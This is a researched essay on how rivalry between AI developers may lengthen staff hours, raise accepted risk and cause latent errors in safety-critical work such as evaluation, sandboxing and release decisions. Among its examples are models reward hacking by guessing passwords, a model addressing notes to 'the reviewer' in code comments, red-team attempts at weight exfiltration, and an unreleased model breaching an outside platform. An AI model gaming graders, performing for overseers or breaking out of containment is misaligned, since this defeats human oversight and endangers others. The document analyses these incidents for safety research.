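# Workforce fatigue, risk tolerance and safety-critical error under competitive pressure at AI developers

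## Safety-critical work at an AI developer and how rivalry might cause errors in it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and compete to release them first. They also employ the people who find out whether a new model is dangerous, keep it contained in the meantime, and decide who may use it. One worry is that rivalry shortens schedules and lengthens working days, and that tired, hurried people judge risk differently and make more mistakes in the checks everyone else relies on.

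Researchers have tested parts of this argument in hospitals, on flight decks and in sleep laboratories, but nobody appears to have published a study that measures both staff fatigue and error rates inside an AI developer. Conclusions about AI developers therefore rely on inference from their disclosures about their own work and from findings about tired people in other occupations.

Work at an AI developer is safety-critical if its failure could let a dangerous model or behaviour through. This work consists of evaluation, training oversight, containment, security and release decisions. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform caused by lost sleep, long time awake, the time of day or sustained work. Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by chronic work stress. The two often occur together, but a person can have either one without the other.

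Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm a person or organisation will accept for a given gain. A safety-critical error is an unintended mistake in safety-critical work, whether or not it causes harm. In *Understanding adverse events*, the psychologist James Reason (1995) distinguished errors, which are problems of handling information, from violations, which are problems of motivation and call for different remedies. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test machine connected to the internet has made an error. A manager who knows that the testing was insufficient and releases the system anyway has accepted a risk, and being better rested might not have changed the decision.

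### One model from training to release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of partners Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model. It is a good example to follow because the company described at length how it handled the model in a system card, the safety document it publishes with each major release. Newer models have since overtaken Mythos Preview, but the stages of handling a model are much the same.

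Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of web pages, private datasets and machine-written text that engineers have filtered and cleaned. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic scorer grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task and its scorer make up a training environment. Staff have to check these environments as well as build them, because a scorer with a loophole trains the model to use the loophole, which researchers call reward hacking.

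Some of that checking happens during training. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They threw away three days of training and resumed from a version that didn't do this. The volume of training environments was harder to deal with. By that spring the company was producing them faster than its automated systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on the ones those systems flagged. Staff also monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic tries to keep this text out of the scoring, for fear that a model graded on its reasoning would learn to hide it.

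Anthropic used to let employees work with a snapshot of a model, a copy saved during training, as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview seemed capable enough to do damage inside the company's own systems, so Anthropic first kept it out of its coding tools for 24 hours. A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff (people who study whether a model behaves as intended, what goes on inside it, and how to protect it) ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. For example, the team replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that constitute it. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

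Many such tests need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should prevent a model from reaching real systems. Somebody has to configure the sandbox and confirm before the run that the model cannot get out. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake.

Once employees start using a model, monitoring systems start producing alerts about it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that one automated monitor on its internal coding agents raised around 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

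Developers do this work while also evaluating models for release. Experts spent many hundreds of hours on the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview alone, which included inspecting hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks. Subject-matter experts wrote up their findings on dangerous capabilities, colleagues commented, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the model changed the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Anthropic judged that risk still low, but limited the release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems.

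Safety-critical work continues after release. Anthropic keeps rapid-response measures ready for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. By August 2026 it had also added a classifier that ends a test run and alerts a human when a model tries to break out. Somebody has to be available to answer such alerts, so presumably some staff stay on call through nights and weekends.

### Active and latent errors

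Few of the tasks just described resemble flying a plane, where a wrong move shows at once. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), written after disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, distinguishes two ways in which people contribute to accidents. Active failures have an immediate bad effect and usually come from people at the controls. Latent failures lie dormant, sometimes for years, until a local trigger exposes them, and they come mostly from designers, managers and maintenance staff. Reason cites a nuclear industry analysis that traced 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. At least 92% of the causes were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%.

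A latent error is a mistake that lies unnoticed in a system until other conditions expose it. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, which became the best-known picture of the idea. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident requires the holes in many slices to line up. Reason also widened the term to "latent conditions", which can arise from sensible decisions.

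Much safety-critical work at an AI developer produces latent errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a clear case. Some environments for training the model to operate a computer opened on a login screen and supplied no password, so the model earned reward by guessing one, and the guessing spread to other tasks. Staff then audited every environment of this type and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. People had tested these environments before use, but with older, weaker models that could not find the hacks. Nobody rechecked the old environments after the testing improved, so the flaws were still there when a more capable model arrived and became the trigger, in Reason's sense.

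Safeguards can also fail silently, because a filter that is switched off looks the same from outside as one with nothing to flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both blocking and logging on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026.

This delay makes the effect of fatigue hard to study. A hospital can often match a wrong dose to the shift when it was given, but if an auditor finds a flaw in a training environment months after an engineer introduced it, linking the flaw to anyone's lack of sleep is much harder. Researchers can therefore learn little about fatigue from a developer's error count alone, even a large one.

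Reason acknowledged a weakness in the theory. If investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident, the theory could explain any accident but would not help predict one. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and searched them for defects, flagging more than 10% of the environments then in use. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can find latent errors in this work if they have time to search for them.

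### The proposed chain

Spelled out, the argument from rivalry to error makes five claims:

1. Rivalry between developers shortens schedules and lengthens working hours.
2. Long hours and lost sleep make skilled people perform worse.
3. Tired people, and people facing deadlines, take risks that they would otherwise refuse.
4. People with more to review than they can read miss errors.
5. Repeated success without disaster lowers the standard that people apply next time.

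"Chain" is a convenient but slightly misleading word. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on the literature on industrial disasters, that accidents result from combinations of contributing factors rather than simple linear causal chains. They also fault the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random when an organisation's structure makes some failures likely. Their objection is fair, since overload can cause a team working normal hours to miss errors, and standards can slip at a company with no rivals. Evidence against one claim therefore weakens the overall account but does not refute the other claims.

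Reason argued that organisations tend to put production ahead of safety because feedback about production is quick and clear, whereas feedback about safety is sparse and often misleading. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that competition adds to this tendency, and that the people at AI developers who urge caution now carry the burden of proof. Kroll and colleagues write that managers tend to make up for delays by cutting into safety margins. Both papers reason largely from past disasters in other industries. Dated records from inside developers would be stronger evidence, especially if they showed that working hours rose and testing windows (the time between a model being ready to test and its planned release) shrank soon after a rival's announcement. Equally long hours at developers with no close competitor would count against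 the claim that rivalry shapes schedules. Reported hours at AI companies are long, but that alone does not show that rivalry is the cause. Anthropic's month-long freeze also shows that a developer under competitive pressure can still choose delay.

The best evidence on how hours affect performance comes from experiments that assign people to more or less sleep, or to longer or shorter shifts. These results may not transfer to safety work at an AI developer, because reacting to a light on a screen is a different task from judging whether a training environment has a loophole. A developer could resolve much of this doubt by recording how long reviewers had slept and worked, then checking how often a later audit overturned their decisions. It would have to compare each reviewer's decisions across different days, since the people who work longest may also be the most skilled or get the hardest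 cases. If audited quality stayed the same as hours rose, that would count strongly against the claim that long hours make reviewers' decisions worse.

Researchers need separate evidence on risk-taking, because slower or more careless workers do not necessarily take more risks. Tired people might even become more cautious. The useful experiments vary sleep and deadlines separately and measure what people choose when they know the odds.

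Overload is the easiest of the five to test. A developer can plant known flaws in a review queue, lengthen the queue, and count how many flaws the reviewers catch. Anthropic has already reported something close to the predicted effect. Employees who approve their coding agents' commands do so with little caution, probably because the overwhelming majority of these reviews find nothing malicious, an explanation that doesn't require the employees to be tired.

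So far, the evidence for the claim about repeated success is historical. Barkett and colleagues chose three exhaustively documented disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how standards drift but not how often the drift ends badly. A dated list of a developer's release thresholds, and of the exceptions it granted, would show whether standards loosened after uneventful launches. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview was a new requirement, which suggests that standards became stricter. This is weak evidence, though, because the model was also more capable than its predecessors, and the risk may have grown faster than the precautions.

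Deadlines can cause errors even in people who are well rested. Reason lists time pressure and fatigue as separate conditions that provoke error, alongside understaffing, inexperience and poor equipment. The same 24-hour check would have given rested testers just as little time. Anthropic later found that the most concerning behaviours had come to light only in internal use after the check. It gave the short window as one reason, because it had encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

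Fatigue and deadline pressure usually occur together in real accidents. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Its crew was overworked and short-handed, and, as Reason notes, managers were also pressing hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. Nobody can now say how much each cause contributed. At an AI developer, the right remedy depends on which cause matters more. If fatigue causes most errors, a longer testing window will help less than hoped when the same exhausted people staff it. If deadlines cause most errors, a cap on working hours could make matters worse, because staff would have less time to run the same tests.

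## Why competing developers accept more risk than they would alone

Managers at an AI developer decide when a model should ship, which largely determines how much time and rest its testers get. A company's risk tolerance shows in decisions such as how long testing lasts, how many people do it, and which results would stop a release. It may differ from the risk tolerance of the company's employees. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported this alongside similar warnings from other insiders, and described executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

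According to the theory of technology races, leaders who dislike a risk may still take it if caution would let a rival finish first. Leaders might also accept a risk because they think it is small or don't much mind it.

### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

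A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The only drawback of precautions in this model is that they set a team back in the race, so a team with no rivals would take full precautions (s = 1), and all of the danger comes from competition.

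Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − D. Winning this way is worth about s − D to the trailing team, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI succeeds multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The trailing team is indifferent when

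s − D = s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s = D/e. If the leader were any more careful than this, the trailing team would gain by undercutting it. So the leader sets s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and enmity of e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The trailing team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would rather win with almost no precautions than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the trailing team could not overtake it even that way. With e = 0.5, the leader can choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The trailing team expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, the same as it would get by winning with a safety level of 0.2. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader takes every precaution.

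The leader wins in all of these cases. It cuts safety only because somebody is close behind.

Teams that know more about each other can be more dangerous. Suppose e = 1 and each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both capabilities are public. With five teams and public capabilities, it is about 67%. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release models, so their situation is probably closest to the public case. When enmity and the spread of capabilities are both low, however, public information can be safer than private information.

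These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues note that they give every team the same level of enmity, ignore uncertainty about safety levels, and calculate the equilibrium without modelling how teams reach it. They also model a single race for one prize, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and can learn from each other's failures. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that precautions always slow development, although repairing a faulty training environment might well produce a better AI model.

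The model also leaves out fatigue. A developer could lower s by cancelling a test, or by telling the same staff to run it in half the time. If staff make mistakes because they are rushed, the leaders may not realise how far s has fallen.

### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single race with an evolutionary model, in which developers choose between safe and unsafe behaviour and successful strategies spread through the population. The results depend heavily on how quickly a developer can reach dominance. If it can happen soon, developers who ignore precautions win, and society is worse off. In a long race, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a regulator who treated every race as dangerous could do harm.

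These models describe what calculating players would do, or which strategies would spread. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had gone further received 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

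Choosing Unsafe also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. This chance was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 units each over nine rounds, while two who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. Participants still chose Unsafe frequently. Under the 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 units each, so choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless there.

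Both hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance failed. Participants facing a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race.

In exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the two players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This supports the idea that people drop precautions in response to rivals, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading such associations as causal.

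The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the estimates for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

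A bigger problem is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment does not test whether companies accept more risk in competition than they would alone. That would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone, with the same rewards for speed. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests that are somewhat more relevant. Participants often took more risk when it could improve their standing relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, and when the winner took most of the prize.

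### Airlines, trucks and hospitals

The theory can be checked against real companies in industries with long accident records. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Lower profits were associated with higher rates of accidents and incidents, especially at smaller carriers. This fits the idea that companies under financial pressure economise on safety. But low profits can have causes other than competition, and bad management could make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

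Many American truck drivers are paid by the mile, so a low rate gives them a reason to drive for longer, even when tired. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, studied a large trucking company that raised wages by an average of 39% in 1997. Drivers who worked there before and after the raise had fewer crashes after it. If competition holds down pay, it could plausibly cause crashes. Low pay probably matters much less at AI developers, whose technical staff are very well paid.

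Other evidence goes against the simple theory. The United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, and competition increased sharply. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992) found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous, as accident rates continued their long decline. In England, a 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more at hospitals facing more competition.

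I think the details of these two cases matter more than the score of studies for and against.

After 1978, American regulators removed the economic rules for airlines but kept the safety rules. English hospitals received fixed prices for most treatments, so they had to compete on quality instead of price. AI developers work under much newer safety rules, and they compete partly on speed. The leading developers can raise money easily and are more likely to be short of time, so Rose's finding about airlines short of money is an imperfect guide to their behavior.

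### When rivalry rewards caution

Competition can also make companies safer. A developer whose coding agent deletes a customer's files may lose the customer, face a lawsuit and find it harder to recruit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the hopeful version of this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

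Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for it. It is easier to check the related claim that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition creates a real race to the bottom, and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

Developers have the strongest commercial reason to be careful where customers can see a failure. Customers will notice an unreliable coding agent within hours, but they can't tell that a developer rushed its tests of whether a model helps people make bioweapons. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a catastrophe less than the harm would justify, because a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns. Markets are therefore least likely to punish latent errors in safety-critical work in time to prevent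 harm.

Even so, developers have recently slowed down in ways a simple race to the bottom would not predict. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new requirements slow releases. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

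These pauses are only weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because OpenAI's August pause followed a serious public incident. A developer also loses less by pausing if its closest rival is slowing down.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Two developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. One is OpenAI, which revised its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open new ones. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards.

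OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's careless release. The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk the world already faces, which limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

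This rule is more careful than simply matching competitors. If every developer followed it, none could be the first to loosen safeguards. But a single developer that didn't follow it could lower the minimum safeguards for all the others, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased. OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

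Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out one set whatever its rivals do. The other, more ambitious set consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone.

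Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

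Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some protections that the old policy implied might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

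Anthropic explains in an appendix to the new policy how its actions will depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

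The first of these commitments closely resembles the result s = D/e, in which safety increases with the size of the lead. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic did add a requirement that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, both approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

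These documents are good evidence that both companies consider rivals when deciding how much risk to accept, but weaker evidence that rivals force them to accept it, because a company that wants to move quickly can also use competition as an excuse. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce when it adjusts safeguards because of a rival, outsiders will find it easier to tell whether competition is the real reason.

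Conditional commitments may also make the race worse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting the change openly, but argued that it had broken promises people relied on and made future coordination harder, between labs and with governments. The experiment partly supports this objection, since participants responded to what their rivals had just done. A developer that expects others to drop their precautions has less reason to keep its own, and proposals to slow down together depend on companies believing each other.

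Anthropic has since softened its position slightly. In April 2026, in a revision it described as mostly a clarification, it added that it might pause in situations that the appendix does not cover. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic's pause in November suggests that the statement was sincere, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can rely much less on a promise to consider pausing than on a promise to pause.

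## How many hours staff at AI developers work

No major AI developer appears to publish records of how long its employees work. Outsiders rely on journalists' interviews and a few people's accounts of their own weeks. Based on this evidence, some technical staff at the leading companies probably work 60 to 80 hours a week regularly, and more than 90 occasionally. The evidence is weak for the typical employee's hours, and weaker still for the hours of people who test models for danger.

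### Reports from inside the companies

The highest figures come from *The Wall Street Journal*. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, October 2025) reported on top researchers and executives at the biggest Silicon Valley labs. They worked 80 to 100 hours a week, according to PYMNTS's summary, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the reporters that everyone was working all the time and that there seemed to be no natural stopping point.

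Calling such weeks "the norm" is probably too strong. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), which drew on the same article, concluded that they appeared to be confined to a small circle of very well-paid experts. A 100-hour week leaves less than ten hours a day for sleep, meals, travel and everything else, so few people are likely to keep it up for long.

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. One of them, a technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025, had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI start-up, except during sprints, the periods of intense work before a release. Employees told the BBC that sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic could last weeks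 and involve more than 90 hours of work a week. Neither company responded to the BBC.

It is unclear how many 90-hour weeks anyone worked in a row. TechSpot's wording suggests that a whole sprint could run at that pace, but Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports only that some employees had worked more than 90 hours within seven days. A month of such weeks would presumably do far more damage than one, because sleep debt, the impairment caused by too little sleep, builds up over successive nights.

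At Meta, a current and a former employee told the BBC that managers moved people onto AI teams with little warning. Staff called this being "drafted", and the former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. The teams' work included infrastructure for measuring how well models do human jobs, which is a kind of evaluation but not necessarily a test for danger. Workers described late nights, weekend shifts and feeling on call even when they weren't working. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since, and it declined to comment.

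The most detailed account, Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), describes a seven-week sprint in which a team of about 17 built Codex, the company's coding agent. French-Owen worked most weekends, was usually up until 11 or midnight, woke with a newborn at 5:30 and headed back to the office by 7. He can't have slept much more than six hours on those nights, partly because of the baby. The night before the launch, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. deploying OpenAI's main server software, then returned for the announcement at 8.

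French-Owen also cautions against generalising from one team. He writes that some OpenAI teams sprinted all the time, while others watched over large training runs or kept a much steadier pace.

### People who test models and write safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. His complaint is more about pace and overconfidence than working hours. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

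Release schedules also affect testers outside the developers. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models before release. Several of its staff had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Ukrainian outlet Babel adds that they were receiving psychological help, and that four sources said tight testing deadlines were affecting staff.

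The institute sells nothing and doesn't compete with the developers, but its testers have to work to the developers' dates. Competition between developers could therefore lengthen the testers' hours too.

Stress leave is weak evidence of fatigue, however, because the *Financial Times*' sources mentioned both their schedules and worries about what the models can do. A former employee of the institute also told the newspaper that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture, which shorter hours would do little to change.

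*Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a survey of about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Because respondents worked on different causes, it is hard to say anything specific about AI safety staff, let alone those at developers. The percentages also mean little without a comparison group, since people in other demanding careers might well give similar answers.

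### The 996 schedule and the law

A "996" schedule runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours including meal breaks. Chinese technology companies made the schedule famous, and China's Supreme People's Court declared it illegal in 2021, after several deaths that Axios links to 12-hour days. The ruling doesn't establish how long people at Chinese AI developers actually work, because employers can ignore the law and researchers can stay late without being told to.

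American companies have since adopted the label. Orosz's *The Pulse #142* (2025) reports that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, expects staff to work more than 80 hours a week. Seoul Shinmun's *하루 12시간, 과로할 직원 구해요* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, advertised for a chief of staff who would work in the office from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. for three years and be on call at night and at weekends if needed.

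Published terms like these don't depend on anyone's memory, but neither company is a leading developer of frontier models. The nearest equivalent at a leading developer is a recommendation from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who in February 2025 told staff working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity (Fortune, 2025).

American federal law sets no maximum for adults' working hours, so the law does little to limit hours at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff are mostly in the United States. The European Union limits the average week to 48 hours including overtime, as Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid* points out. Britain kept this limit after leaving the EU but allows individual workers to opt out.

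For contractors who rate models' answers, the number of minutes allowed per answer may be a better measure of the risk of error than weekly hours. A rater who works 20 hours a week can be well rested and still rush every judgment if a timer or payment per task leaves only a few minutes to check a long answer. Developers use these ratings to train and test models, so a hurried rating can become a latent error.

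### Why the hours are long

According to French-Owen, OpenAI felt competitive pressure to launch a coding agent as other companies' tools spread, its staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely, and the Codex team pushed hard because "every week counted".

Competition for staff can also interfere with rest. In mid-2025, when some employees were working up to 80 hours a week, OpenAI paused most of its operations for a week so that people could recover. A product manager said the company had planned the break. Meta was then offering OpenAI's researchers very large pay packages, and The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that one OpenAI executive expected Meta to use the week to pressure people to decide quickly. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that he and other leaders were working "around the clock" to talk to those with offers.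 Chen also complained that OpenAI had become too focused on keeping up with competitors.

But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's steadier teams faced the same rivals as the teams that worked in sprints. The work itself probably explains part of the difference. Nathan Lambert, who trains the open Olmo models, describes in *Burning out* (2025) how much harder it has become to improve a model. Post-training has gone from two or three separate stages to many interconnected model versions that whole teams must coordinate, and each improvement takes more effort or more computing power than it did a year earlier.

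Computing costs also give staff a strong reason to work at night. French-Owen writes that almost every other cost at OpenAI is negligible compared with the cost of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. A large training run uses these chips day and night. If it fails at 3 a.m., waiting until morning to fix it wastes money and the team's allotted time on the chips.

Money is another reason to work long hours. Orosz argues that few people would work 80-hour weeks indefinitely for ordinary pay, but most would do it for one to three years to make $10 million. Shares in a fast-growing AI company make such a sum look achievable. Google hired 40 people from the coding start-up Windsurf ten months after Windsurf launched its main product, and Orosz thinks some of the engineers may have made that much.

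Many founders also believe that the next few years will be decisive because the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will dominate the industry from then on. The start-up Lovable has cited approaching AGI in job descriptions that demand long hours. Orosz doubts the prediction but considers it a major influence on founders' thinking. If it is wrong, people who planned for a short period of intense work will have to keep working for much longer. Lambert calls AI progress "a long-haul" and doesn't expect everyone to reach AGI and then stop working.

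Other people work long hours because they are afraid of losing their jobs. The former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit in October 2025, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing", according to PYMNTS. AI tools may not reduce the work much, since somebody has to check what they produce.

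An agreement between developers to space out their releases might shorten sprints, but it would not remove the other causes of long hours, such as performance reviews and the sense of mission. Some people would work late anyway. A retired software engineer told Orosz that her generation had pulled all-nighters over computers in the 1970s, and she attributed the long hours in AI to the same excitement about a new technology.

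### Hours that people choose

Many people who work these hours defend them. The researchers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* said repeatedly that they worked long hours by choice, though some felt worn down and missed their families. Sewak said she didn't want to let good ideas go unexplored. French-Owen calls the Codex launch one of the highlights of his career. Lambert, who rowed competitively at university, compares training a model to training with an elite team, and writes that work you love doesn't feel like work.

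This is a good reply to the charge that developers exploit their staff, but a much weaker one to worries about safety, because an engineer who has slept for four hours is short of sleep even if they enjoyed the evening. Enjoying the work and controlling their own time might protect people from burnout, but could also make fatigue worse by removing the wish to stop.

Staff are also not entirely free to choose these hours. Lambert thinks the best researchers feel they must work this way or fall behind, and Meta's "drafted" employees could refuse only by leaving. People who can't or won't work such hours tend not to join or stay. Interviews with current staff therefore probably overstate how well people in general would tolerate these hours, while interviews with those who left may understate it.

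### How far to trust the figures

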